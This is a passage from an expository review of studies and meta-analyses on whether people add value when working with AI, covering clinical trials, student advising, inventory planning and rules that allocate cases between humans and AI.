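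The physicians' successes often had an identifiable cause. Some patients told the physician something different from what they had told the AI, for example about whether they were short of breath. In other cases, the physician could see on video that the AI's diagnosis was wrong, as with a patient who had a burst blood vessel in the eye. Physicians were also better at avoiding unnecessary trips to the emergency department. The AI was better at following guidelines and ordering the right tests, and its advantage varied with the complaint. For urinary symptoms, raters preferred the AI in 41% of visits and the physician in 9%. For vaginal symptoms, they preferred each in 14%, though there were only 32 of these visits. With enough cases to be sure of such differences, a clinic could use them to decide where physicians should concentrate.

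The size of the AI's lead is open to doubt. The raters knew which recommendations came from the AI, and in more than half of the visits where the AI and the physician differed, the first two raters disagreed so substantially that a third was needed. K Health, which makes the AI, paid for the study, and its employees took part in the rating. The raters read transcripts and did not watch the videos, so they could not see everything the physician had seen.

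The sample also leaves out 133 visits, about a fifth of those with complete records, in which the AI was unsure whether the patient needed emergency care and withheld its other advice. The clinic could not have replaced the physician with this AI in those visits, however well it did in the others.

### Decisions that change outcomes

Most of the methods above treat a decision as a prediction that can turn out right or wrong. But many decisions also affect the outcome. If a social worker recognises that a child is in danger and prevents the harm, the record shows no harm, and the worker's concern can look like a false alarm.

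The opposite error could also affect the study of bleeding patients. Alur and colleagues counted urgent treatment as a sign that a patient had needed hospital, but patients at home could not receive that treatment. If specialists treated some patients whose bleeding would have stopped by itself, the emergency physicians would seem to have foreseen a "bad" outcome that admission had made more likely. This risk is smaller because a specialist, not the admitting physician, usually decided on the treatment, and because the records showed which patients sent home had to come back. But Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not account for decisions that affect outcomes.

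*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted ExpertTest for a setting where people aim to change the outcome. Advisers at Georgia State University used an early-warning algorithm to help students stay on course for graduation, and logged which of 20 kinds of help they gave at each meeting. One adviser learned that a student had a medical condition that made walking long distances difficult, and worked out a timetable with classrooms close together, which an algorithm using administrative data would not have recommended.

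Schechtman and colleagues define an expert action by three conditions. It must improve the student's outcome, the adviser must have chosen it because of a factor missing from the algorithm's data, and that factor must make the action work better for this student. They prove that records of inputs, actions and outcomes cannot establish that all three conditions hold, by constructing two causal models that generate the same records even though the advisers show expertise in only one.

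Suppose 200 students look identical to the algorithm. An adviser draws up a degree plan for 100 of them, and 60 of those earn high grades, compared with 40 of the other 100. The adviser may have picked the students who would benefit most. Or the plan may help everyone equally, in which case the adviser could have handed it out at random. Or the plan may help nobody, and keen students may be more likely to ask for one.

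The adapted test can still show that an action is related to a later outcome in a way the algorithm's inputs do not explain. After cleaning, the data covered 424 students and 3,507 meetings. The test found such a relationship for five of the 20 kinds of help. Students who got help with a degree plan were more likely to earn high grades that term, and students who got a recommended timetable were more likely to enrol for the next one. The other three, including help with correcting a timetable, were associated with lower grades. The advice might have done harm, but it is at least as likely that advisers gave it to students who were already struggling.

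These five kinds of help made up 67% of the advisers' actions, so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two thirds of those actions were "potentially" expert. The estimate includes every degree plan because degree plans passed the test as a group. Passing is necessary for expertise but does not prove it.

The test also gave the hypothetical algorithm very little information. The researchers matched students only on the current term and on facts known at enrollment, such as high-school grades. An adviser who noticed that a student had failed two courses last term would therefore appear to have information the algorithm could not have, although any early-warning system could include those grades. The advisers' written notes are better evidence because they mention money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances, many of which would not appear in a student's file.

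The records came from a randomised trial, which found that students in the advising programme were seven percentage points more likely to graduate within six years. But the trial compared the whole programme, including the algorithm and specially trained advisers, with ordinary advising. The university would have needed another group of students, helped by the algorithm alone, to find out how much the advisers' own judgement contributed.

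## Experiments with people alone, AI alone and both together

The Georgia State trial had no group that received help from the algorithm alone, but an experiment can include one. To measure the human's added value, researchers need to compare a group with the AI alone to a group with the AI and a human. To test for synergy, they also need a group with the human alone. Many medical experiments leave out the AI-alone group, so they can measure only augmentation.

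### Designing the test

All the arms should use the same cases, and the people and the AI should each get the inputs they would have at work. Otherwise the experiment has the same problems as many head-to-head tests, which take away the human's private information or credit the AI with work that people did.

Researchers should also record each person's answer before and after they see the AI's. The earlier answers show how often only the human was right, and the later ones show whether people kept their answers in those cases. If a team scores exactly as well as its AI, researchers need the earlier answers to tell whether the people had nothing to add or had the right answer and abandoned it.

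However, people may improve between the two answers for reasons unrelated to the AI. In the ALLIANCE trial, 82 physicians diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases, then consulted either a certified AI system or ordinary search tools and answered again. According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026), accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% in the AI group and by a similar amount, from 23.3% to 35.0%, in the other group. Physicians did work faster with the AI, taking 94 seconds per case instead of 206.

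### How many cases

Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases. A reviewer corrects the AI's errors in 4% of all cases and replaces correct answers with wrong ones in 2%, which raises accuracy to 92%. If researchers score the AI with and without the reviewer on the same cases, they need about 1,175 cases for an 80% chance of detecting this gain at the usual 5% significance level.

In 1,175 cases, the reviewer would rescue about 47 and spoil about 23.5, a net gain of 23.5. The standard deviation is about √(47 + 23.5) = 8.4, so the expected gain is 2.8 standard deviations above zero. A result is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard deviations from zero. The expected gain exceeds that threshold by 0.84 standard deviations, which gives the 80% chance of a significant result. The other 94% of cases add no noise because the reviewer leaves their scores unchanged.

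If the AI alone and the AI with the reviewer handle different cases, one may get easier cases than the other. To allow for this, researchers need about 3,210 cases for each, or 6,420 in total.

The number also depends on how much the reviewer intervenes and how good the AI is:

| AI alone | AI with reviewer | Rescued | Spoiled | Cases needed, same cases in both arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 4% | 2% | 1,175 |
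| 90% | 92% | 8% | 6% | 2,745 |
| 99% | 99.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 11,770 |

As AI systems improve, people's contribution therefore becomes harder to measure, even if they still correct the same share of the AI's errors.

These figures assume that the cases are independent, but one doctor's answers tend to resemble each other. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) allowed for a correlation of up to 0.15 between cases from the same doctor. With a correlation of 0.15, five cases from one doctor carry about as much information as three from different doctors. Their trial aimed for 200 to 250 cases, enough to detect a difference of eight percentage points between doctors with and without AI. A trial of that size would usually miss a gain of two points.

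### Knee scans and six other clinical datasets

The knee study in Campagner and colleagues' collection has all the answers needed to compare people alone, AI alone and both together. Twelve radiologists judged 120 lesions on MRI scans before and after seeing a simulated AI's answer. The table gives the published counts, which total 1,548 rather than the 1,440 expected if each radiologist judged each lesion once.

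| Before seeing the AI's answer | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 947 | 11 |
| Only the AI right | 46 | 238 |
| Only the radiologist right | 202 | 21 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 82 |

The AI scored 80%, the radiologists 76% and the two together 77%. Choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have scored about 95%. In 14% of judgements, the radiologist was right and the AI was wrong. But the radiologists' overrides corrected 202 AI errors and introduced 238 new ones, a net loss of 36. They lost another ten by changing answers on which they and the AI had agreed, so they got 46 fewer judgements right than the AI would have alone.

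They did have some ability to tell when they were right. They kept their own answer in 91% of the cases where only they were right, and in 84% of the cases where only the AI was right. They were therefore 1.08 times as likely to insist when right as when wrong, but they needed a ratio of at least 1.27 for their overrides to break even. If they had accepted the AI's answer in 47 more of the 238 cases, they would have outperformed it.

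If all the judgements were independent, a gap this large between the AI and the team would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The true uncertainty is greater because the same 12 people judged the same 120 lesions. The AI was also simulated, so how many of its errors radiologists could catch depended partly on how the researchers built it.

The table below compares the knee study with the other six. The last two columns show the number of cases in which clinicians kept their own answer when the AI's was different.

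| Task | Clinicians' first answer | AI | Final decision | Kept own answer, right | Kept own answer, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee lesions (MRI) | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heartbeat patterns (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk (colonoscopy) | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Ulcerative colitis activity | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
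| Spinal fractures (X-ray) | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Colorectal lesions (video) | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

In the last three studies, the final decisions were better than those of the clinicians or the AI alone, but the clinicians alone were already slightly better than the AI. So none of the seven studies shows people adding value to an AI that outperforms them.

The colorectal study still shows how much better people can be at choosing between their own answer and the AI's. Its 21 endoscopists, working with a real AI tool, kept their own answer in 64% of the cases where only they were right and in 23% of those where only the AI was right. They were 2.7 times as likely to keep their answer when it was right as when it was wrong. At those rates, the knee radiologists and their AI would have scored about 85%, and the other three studies where the AI was stronger would also have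 shown synergy. An AI's mistakes may be easier to spot in colorectal videos than in knee scans, so the comparison does not prove that the radiologists could have learned to choose this well.

The endoscopists also reversed their first answer in 418 cases where the AI had agreed with it, which corrected 245 errors and introduced 173 new ones. Some of their improvement may therefore have come from thinking about the case a second time rather than from the AI's advice.

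### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

In the four studies where the AI was stronger, undue distrust of the AI hurt clinicians far more than automation bias did. Clinicians switched to the AI's wrong answer 9% to 15% of the time when only they were right, but rejected its correct answer 59% to 84% of the time when only the AI was right. This problem differs from the "dominance trap" that Campagner and colleagues suggest a strong AI can create, in which people rely on it too much to correct its errors.

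Automation bias, or accepting the AI's wrong answers, can reduce a person's added value to zero but not below it, because the AI alone would have got the same cases wrong. It can still make people less accurate than they were without the AI. People working with the AI do worse than the AI alone only if they replace some of its correct answers with wrong ones.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment on automation bias in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

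Accuracy fell sharply when the AI was wrong, even among experts. The inexperienced readers also gave a wrong rating about 20% of the time when the AI had supplied the right one. Over all 40 mammograms, their results work out at about 62% correct, compared with 70% for the AI and about 71% for the very experienced readers. Automation bias explains why neither group gained much from correcting the AI's errors, but the inexperienced readers did worse than the AI because they also rejected some of its correct ratings.

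The bias may not be specific to advice from machines. The same paper cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people did worse with inaccurate advice, whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human.

Making people more likely to accept correct AI advice can also make them more likely to accept incorrect advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that a language model's help raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%, but physicians who had been right resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%. Taken at face value, these changes improve the final score only if cases where only the model is right outnumber cases where only the physician is right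 by more than about four to three. The citations may not be the only cause, since advice that comes with a good citation may also be more convincing in other ways.

A better remedy would help people tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, show mathematically that a less accurate AI can be the better partner if its confidence is more informative. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and can choose between two AI systems:

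| | AI's accuracy | How often a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | Accuracy of person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 75% | 92% | 86% |
| System B | 80% | 64% | 81% |

The last column applies Li and Steyvers's formula to these values. System B beats System A head to head, but people do better with System A because they know when to ignore it. The formula assumes a person who knows exactly how often they and the AI are right at each level of confidence. Real people are less skilled, but Li and Steyvers found the same kind of reversal in an experiment where 110 people judged which colour of dot was most common in an animation. An organisation that chooses an AI by its solo score may therefore pick one that is harder for its staff to improve on.

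### Radiologists with more information than the AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether people can use information that an AI lacks. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist worked under several conditions, with or without the AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI had learned from X-rays alone and never received the history.

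Radiologists differ greatly in skill and are expensive to hire, so comparing separate groups would have been impractical. In one version of the experiment, the same radiologists read each X-ray under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the AI's earlier prediction. The averaged opinion of five chest radiology specialists served as the correct answer.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Statistically combining its predictions with the radiologists' unaided judgements raised the score to 0.88, so the radiologists could add value. Part of that value probably came from the clinical history, which reduced their average error by 4%.

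Showing radiologists the AI's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, but reduced it when the AI was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but made those who had been confident, often rightly, that nothing was wrong less accurate.

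To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source:

log of final odds = 0.26 × log of AI's evidence + 0.88 × log of own odds.

The "AI's evidence" is the factor by which the AI's prediction multiplies the odds implied by the disease's usual rate. An ideal reasoner would give both terms a weight of 1 but count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new to them. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight and treated it as independent of their own, which is a form of the correlation neglect described earlier.

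Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients, a radiologist puts one patient's risk at 10%, and the AI puts it at 30%. The AI's figure raises the odds by a factor of 3.9, from 1:9 to 3:7. According to the formula, the radiologist will settle on about 17%. But the radiologist may already have seen and dismissed whatever raised the AI's estimate. For predictions in this uncertain range, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas an ideal reasoner would have lowered them.

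People who give the AI too little weight still move in the right direction, only not far enough, so underweighting alone cannot make them less accurate than they were without it. Agarwal and colleagues prove this and show that people can move in the wrong direction if they ignore the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. Encouraging radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore backfire if they continued to double-count shared evidence.

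Individual results also varied around the average, and about 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit, but later research on the same experiment found larger gains among those who judged their own accuracy more realistically.

Agarwal and colleagues used the results to calculate who should handle each case. For one common finding, if missing it is harmful enough, radiologists should be involved in about half of the cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction, and the AI should decide the rest alone. The researchers did not test this rule in a trial, and the AI dates from 2019. The calculation suggests that people can add value even when showing them the AI's answer does not help.

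*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on how people respond to AI recommendations, also found that participants gave too much weight to their own first assessments. Its reanalysis of the radiology data found suggestive evidence of similar habits among professionals.

### Physicians with GPT-4

The trial by Goh and colleagues became the best-known example of doctors failing to benefit from a stronger AI. In late 2023, 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases. All had their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

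The trial was designed mainly to measure how much GPT-4 helped physicians. The estimated benefit was two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so GPT-4 could have helped somewhat or done slight harm. The score for GPT-4 alone came from only three runs through the six cases, but it was so much higher that the physicians almost certainly failed to use what the AI could offer.

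The physicians may not have had the same GPT-4 to work with, though. For the AI-alone runs, the researchers refined a prompt and entered each full case, while the physicians had to decide for themselves what to ask. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial did not test why physicians fell short. They may have written poor prompts, clung to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions.

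The scoring may also have favoured the AI. Physicians earned points for listing plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, and next steps, so they lost marks for omitting obvious points. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem in its scoring, which penalises omissions more heavily than unnecessary tests. In that study, nine primary care physicians improved from 50.5% to 70.0% after reviewing an AI's recommendations. They had lost marks mostly for omissions rather than unsafe proposals, and a checklist might also have fixed some of those omissions.

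*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same cases to test whether a better way of combining physicians and AI would help. The study gave 70 physicians a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with the physician's and highlighted the differences. Physicians who consulted it from the start scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% initially and 82% after consulting it and revising their answers.

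The arrangement mattered, since physicians now gained seven to ten points instead of two. But the AI alone scored 87% according to the paper's results section (90% in its abstract), so there was still no sign that the physicians added value. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between the AI alone and physicians using it, but they had only 30 AI-alone answers, too few to show that the two were equal.

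Physicians mostly made good use of the AI's advice. After receiving it, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The transcripts also showed a flaw in the design. The AI was told to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but its analysis appeared to borrow from that answer. If an AI adopts the physician's mistakes, the two are less able to correct each other.

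GPT-4 also helped physicians make treatment decisions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to manage the patients in five written cases. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher but took about two minutes longer per case. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that here too, adding a physician to GPT-4 did not automatically improve on GPT-4 alone.

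These trials all used versions of GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed. Better models leave physicians fewer errors to correct but may also give clearer explanations, so the size and even the direction of the effect could differ today.

### Stock planners who outperformed their AI

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, people added value to a stronger AI. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants played a game of repeatedly ordering stock for a shop, using sales data from real fashion products. Each played up to three products, with a different arrangement for each. The score was profit as a fraction of what a perfect planner could earn by meeting all demand with no stock left over.

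| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard ordering formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| AI advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| AI, with a person giving guidance every four rounds | 0.464 |
| Person advised by the AI and the formula | 0.534 |

The AI, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, slightly outperformed the people who did not have its advice. People who saw its recommendation and reasoning before placing each order scored about 10% higher, averaged over the three products, than the better of the two alone, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. When people could only give occasional guidance, the result was slightly worse than leaving the AI alone. Similar people working with the same AI therefore improved or worsened the result depending on when they could intervene.

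The researchers also checked that the average didn't just reflect weak planners copying the AI while strong ones ignored it. Anyone playing the same product a second time would know what was coming, so they compared the spread of scores across different people. Suppose 80% of people would score 0.5 or less even if each could use the better of their own score and the AI's, but only 20% of people working with the AI score that low. Then at least 60% must have done better with the AI than they or the AI would have done alone. In the real scores, the minimum was 30%, 36% and 60% for the three products. The average gain per person was clearly positive for only one of them.

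People often changed the AI's orders after a sudden jump in demand or when they expected a seasonal change. In one of the games, some orders never arrived, but the formula still counted them as stock on its way. The AI sometimes did not account for this and ordered too little, while participants realised the goods were not coming and ordered more.

None of this required private information, because the AI also received the sales and delivery records. The participants reasoned about the same things as the AI but made different mistakes. A better model, or a simple program that flags overdue deliveries, could therefore catch the same errors. A second AI model might have caught them too, but the experiment did not test this.

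## Pooled results from many experiments

The stock planners improved on a stronger AI, while the knee radiologists did worse than their AI. A meta-analysis, which averages the effects from many experiments, can show which result is more typical. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. When the AI outperformed people, adding people made the results worse on average. This finding is the strongest empirical support for the argument that people have nothing to add to an AI that outperforms them.

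### How the pooling worked

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for papers published from January 2020 to June 2023. They found 5,126 and kept 74. Each paper had to describe an original experiment and report all three scores in enough detail to calculate the size of the differences. Many experiments tested several arrangements or measured performance in several ways, so the 106 experiments produced 370 effect sizes. Results from the same experiment tend to be similar, and the statistical model accounted for this.

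The experiments used different measures, including accuracy, error rates and ratings of quality. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (team's average score − comparison's average score) / standard deviation of scores between participants,

with a small correction for experiments that had few participants. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

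Suppose the better of the person and the AI scores 80% alone, and participants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A g of −0.23 then means the team scores about 77.7%. If the standard deviation is only 4 points, the same g means the team scores about 79.1%. An organisation therefore can't tell from g alone how many extra errors to expect.

Human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The table breaks these results down by whether the person or the AI was stronger and by type of task. In decision tasks, participants chose between options or gave a number. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image.

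| | Effect sizes | Team against people alone | Team against AI alone | Team against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | 0.64 | 0.30 | −0.23 |
| AI stronger | 249 | 0.74 | −0.53 | −0.54 |
| People stronger | 121 | 0.40 | 2.20 | 0.46 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | 0.65 | 0.22 | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.52 | 1.07 | 0.19 |

### Why the sign depends on who is stronger

The comparison with the AI alone measures the human's added value. Across all the experiments it was 0.30, though the interval (−0.03 to 0.62) just includes zero. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the school's announcement of the study, says the teams did not surpass AI systems working alone. That is true where the AI was stronger, but the overall estimate is positive because people added a great deal where they were stronger. An organisation that already knows which party is stronger should use the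 row that matches its own case instead of the overall average.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with a study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, which used the same design and a 73% accurate AI for several tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. People identifying birds in photographs scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so they added 17 points to the AI's score.

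Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but much of the split follows from the choice of baseline. Where people are stronger, the team has to beat people alone, so any benefit they get from the AI's advice counts as synergy. Augmentation and synergy are then the same comparison, and both come to 0.39 when the researchers analyse those experiments separately. (The table's 0.40 and 0.46 differ only because of how the joint model weights the experiments.)

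People benefited from the AI's advice in both groups, and they benefited more where the AI was stronger. In the Cabrera study, advice raised people's scores by 14 points on the hotel reviews and by nine on the birds. The reviews still count as a failure because the team had to beat the AI's 73% rather than the person's 55%. When the AI was stronger than the person, a typical team scored between the two, as one would expect if people followed only some of the AI's advice.

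The difference between decision and creation tasks may have the same explanation. On creation tasks, teams outperformed the AI by much more than they outperformed people, which suggests that the AI usually did worse than people. The gain of 0.19 on these tasks was not clearly different from zero, although it was significantly better than the result for decision tasks.

### Losses with a stronger AI

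The pooled result of −0.54 is a strong reason for caution about the arrangements that researchers tested. An organisation that shows staff a stronger AI's advice and leaves the final decision to them should expect to do worse than the AI alone, unless it has evidence that its case is an exception.

But a loss cannot show that people had no useful information. People with nothing to add could accept every answer and match the AI, which would give a g of zero. A loss in a decision task means that they made bad overrides (see "Experiments with people alone, AI alone and both together" for the causes). The knee radiologists did so even though they had many correct answers that their AI had missed. A meta-analysis of final scores measures the value people added and cannot recover how much they could have added.

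Many participants also had little chance to know anything the AI didn't. Of the 370 effect sizes, 164 came from experiments with crowdworkers, whom researchers hire online for short tasks. A crowdworker reading a hotel review on a screen could draw on general knowledge, but had nothing like what a doctor learns by talking to a patient. The selection rules also excluded tasks that people or the AI could not do alone, because those tasks have no solo score for comparison.

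### Who had the last word

In more than 95% of the arrangements, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. The average therefore says little about other ways of combining the two. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance:

- Physical therapists gave an AI feedback on features of each patient, and the AI then made the assessment. It was 93% accurate, compared with 87% without the therapists and 75% for the therapists alone.
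- An AI classified the images on which it expected to do better than a person and passed on the rest. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 75% for the AI and 67% for people.
- An AI drafted summaries of online posts, and people edited them. The results scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the AI and 5.8 for people writing their own.

The therapists and the people classifying images were less accurate than the AI, yet they raised its accuracy by six and nine points, respectively. The therapists' role was close to the one Sawyer recommended. These experiments disprove the claim that every arrangement with a stronger AI fails, but they are far too few to show that dividing the work usually succeeds. The pooled g for all three was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87.

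### Variation between experiments

Results varied widely around the average. In 140 of the 315 effect sizes for decision tasks scored by accuracy, the team outperformed its better member. Some of those results will be due to chance, but Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the variation in synergy. The rest comes from real differences between tasks, people, AI systems and ways of working.

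Their figures for the experiments with a stronger AI imply that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 1.1 around an average of −0.53. If the effects follow a bell curve, people add value in roughly a third of such cases. That is a strong assumption, so the fraction is only a rough guide, but people can clearly add value in a large minority of cases even when the average effect is negative.

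It is harder to say what distinguishes the successes. Whether the AI explained its answers or displayed its confidence made no significant difference on average. Göndöcs, Horváth and Dörfler reviewed experiments from 2018 to 2024 in *Uncovering the dynamics of human-AI hybrid performance* and identified 24 factors that affect how well people and AI perform together, many of which interact. With so many possible influences, few of the 106 pooled experiments differ from each other in only one respect.

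Results also seemed to improve over time, from −0.56 in papers from 2020 to 0.11 in papers from 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues call this a potential sign of progress. But the teams' lead over the AI grew much more than their lead over people, which suggests that later experiments simply used tasks where the AI was weaker relative to people.

### Publication bias and old AI systems

If journals prefer to publish successes, a meta-analysis will make teams look better than they are. This bias tends to be clearest in small experiments, because they need a large effect to reach statistical significance. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of it when comparing teams with people alone, so the true benefit of AI advice may be smaller than 0.64. They found none when comparing teams with the better of the person or the AI alone. A preference for successes would have hidden losses, so it cannot easily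 explain why the average in that comparison was negative.

A different kind of selection could matter more, because the tasks researchers choose to study may not resemble the work that organisations do. Using the better of two measured scores as the baseline also makes it slightly too high, because the better score is partly due to luck. That bias should be small where the AI leads by a wide margin.

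The AI systems studied are a bigger concern. All the papers appeared by June 2023, and for 65 of the 370 effect sizes, the experimenters simulated the AI. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that most of the experiments predate the leading language models and often used simple classifiers. In their view, the effect sizes describe that body of research and may not apply to collaboration with current systems.

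### Rare and costly errors

One referee raised a more basic objection, recorded in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* file. The first version of the paper covered only 25 studies and proposed a new test of how well people and AI perform together. The referee wrote that people supervise AI in high-stakes work mainly to prevent rare, serious errors, which average performance does not capture. The referee added that even an error rate of 0.1% can cripple a software system.

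Vaccaro and colleagues agreed that it may be worth keeping people who prevent rare disasters, even if the AI is more accurate and cheaper on average. They added a discussion of this but could not settle the question with their data. Some experiments tested people on as few as 15 different images, and others on as many as 500. An AI error that occurs once in 1,000 cases has about a 1.5% chance of appearing among 15 images and a 39% chance among 500.

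The referee's argument therefore remains largely untested. People may be good at catching rare errors, but the few harmful errors at the Cedars-Sinai clinic suggest that they may also miss the same ones as the AI.

The referees also improved the analysis. One asked for separate results for each combination of baseline and stronger party, which led to the two matching figures of 0.39. Another objected to the term "weak synergy" for teams that only outperform people working alone, since the term would also cover people using word processors and search engines. Vaccaro and colleagues renamed it "human augmentation".

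### Generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies. AI agents searched for papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with generative AI outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.53, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52).

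These results are similar to the earlier ones, which makes it harder to blame the losses on old classifiers. But the second figure is based on only 54 experiments, because most studies of generative AI never measured the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the loss to 0.20. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the models were probably well behind today's best.

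Automation may also have introduced errors. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an AI model from a different company checked another 30. The second model agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and it found no mistakes in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes it reviewed. But two AI models can make the same mistake, and the researchers describe their own checks as small.

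*AutoAnalysis* also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of the work, compared both with people alone and with whichever did better alone. This fits the therapist and image experiments. But the researchers compared many features without correcting for the number of comparisons, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways. The researchers treat the pattern as an idea to test.

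### Reviews of healthcare

In *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and similarly found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the two together rarely outperform both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Clinicians benefited more when they looked at the case and the AI's output at the same time.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and reported much more favorable results, with positive findings in 121 of them (86%). But "positive" could mean better performance, faster work or greater acceptance by users, usually compared with people working without AI. A study could therefore count as positive even if the AI alone would have done better. Strong and colleagues warn against reading the 86% as an estimate of effectiveness. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that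 compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported how the AI performed alone.

In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians using a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone in studies that tested both. They call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

These reviews and both meta-analyses agree that AI usually helps people, but that it is much harder for a person and an AI together to outperform the better of the two working alone. They cover overlapping subjects and share the gaps in the underlying research, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than one might expect from the number of reviews.

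### Learning when to trust the AI

Some of the losses may come from giving people no chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most of the experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as feedback on whether their answers were right. For example, a radiologist who never finds out which overrides were mistakes has little basis for improving later decisions about when to override the AI.

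Experiments that gave such feedback showed somewhat higher synergy. Those that combined it with explanations from the AI showed positive synergy on average, while explanations without feedback were associated with losses. People may need to see the outcomes before they can tell which explanations to trust. However, this evidence comes from comparing different studies, and the tasks where researchers can easily give feedback may also be those where people can most easily spot the AI's mistakes.

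## Trials of rules that decide who decides

Feedback may teach people when to trust an AI, but an organisation can also make that decision for them with a fixed rule. The simplest allocation rule sends a case to a person whenever the AI's confidence is low. A more complex one uses past cases to estimate whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. Under statistical pooling, both answer every case independently and a formula combines their answers. These rules prevent people from wrongly overriding the AI, but they help only if some measurable feature identifies the cases that people judge better than the AI.

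### A rule for checking facts

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a confidence rule at Google DeepMind. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences, taken from the Gemini chatbot's replies to real users, was accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had voted on the correct answer for each sentence. The rule works as follows:

1. An AI splits the sentence into separate claims, searches the web for evidence and rates the sentence accurate or inaccurate. It does this 50 times, and a format check discards about a third of the attempts.
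2. The most common rating becomes the AI's answer. The AI's confidence is the share of the remaining attempts that gave that answer, so it lies between 0.5 and 1.
3. If the confidence is above 0.62, the AI's answer stands.
4. If not, the majority vote of several online workers, who have not seen the AI's answer, decides.

The table shows how this worked out. Its first row follows from the other two.

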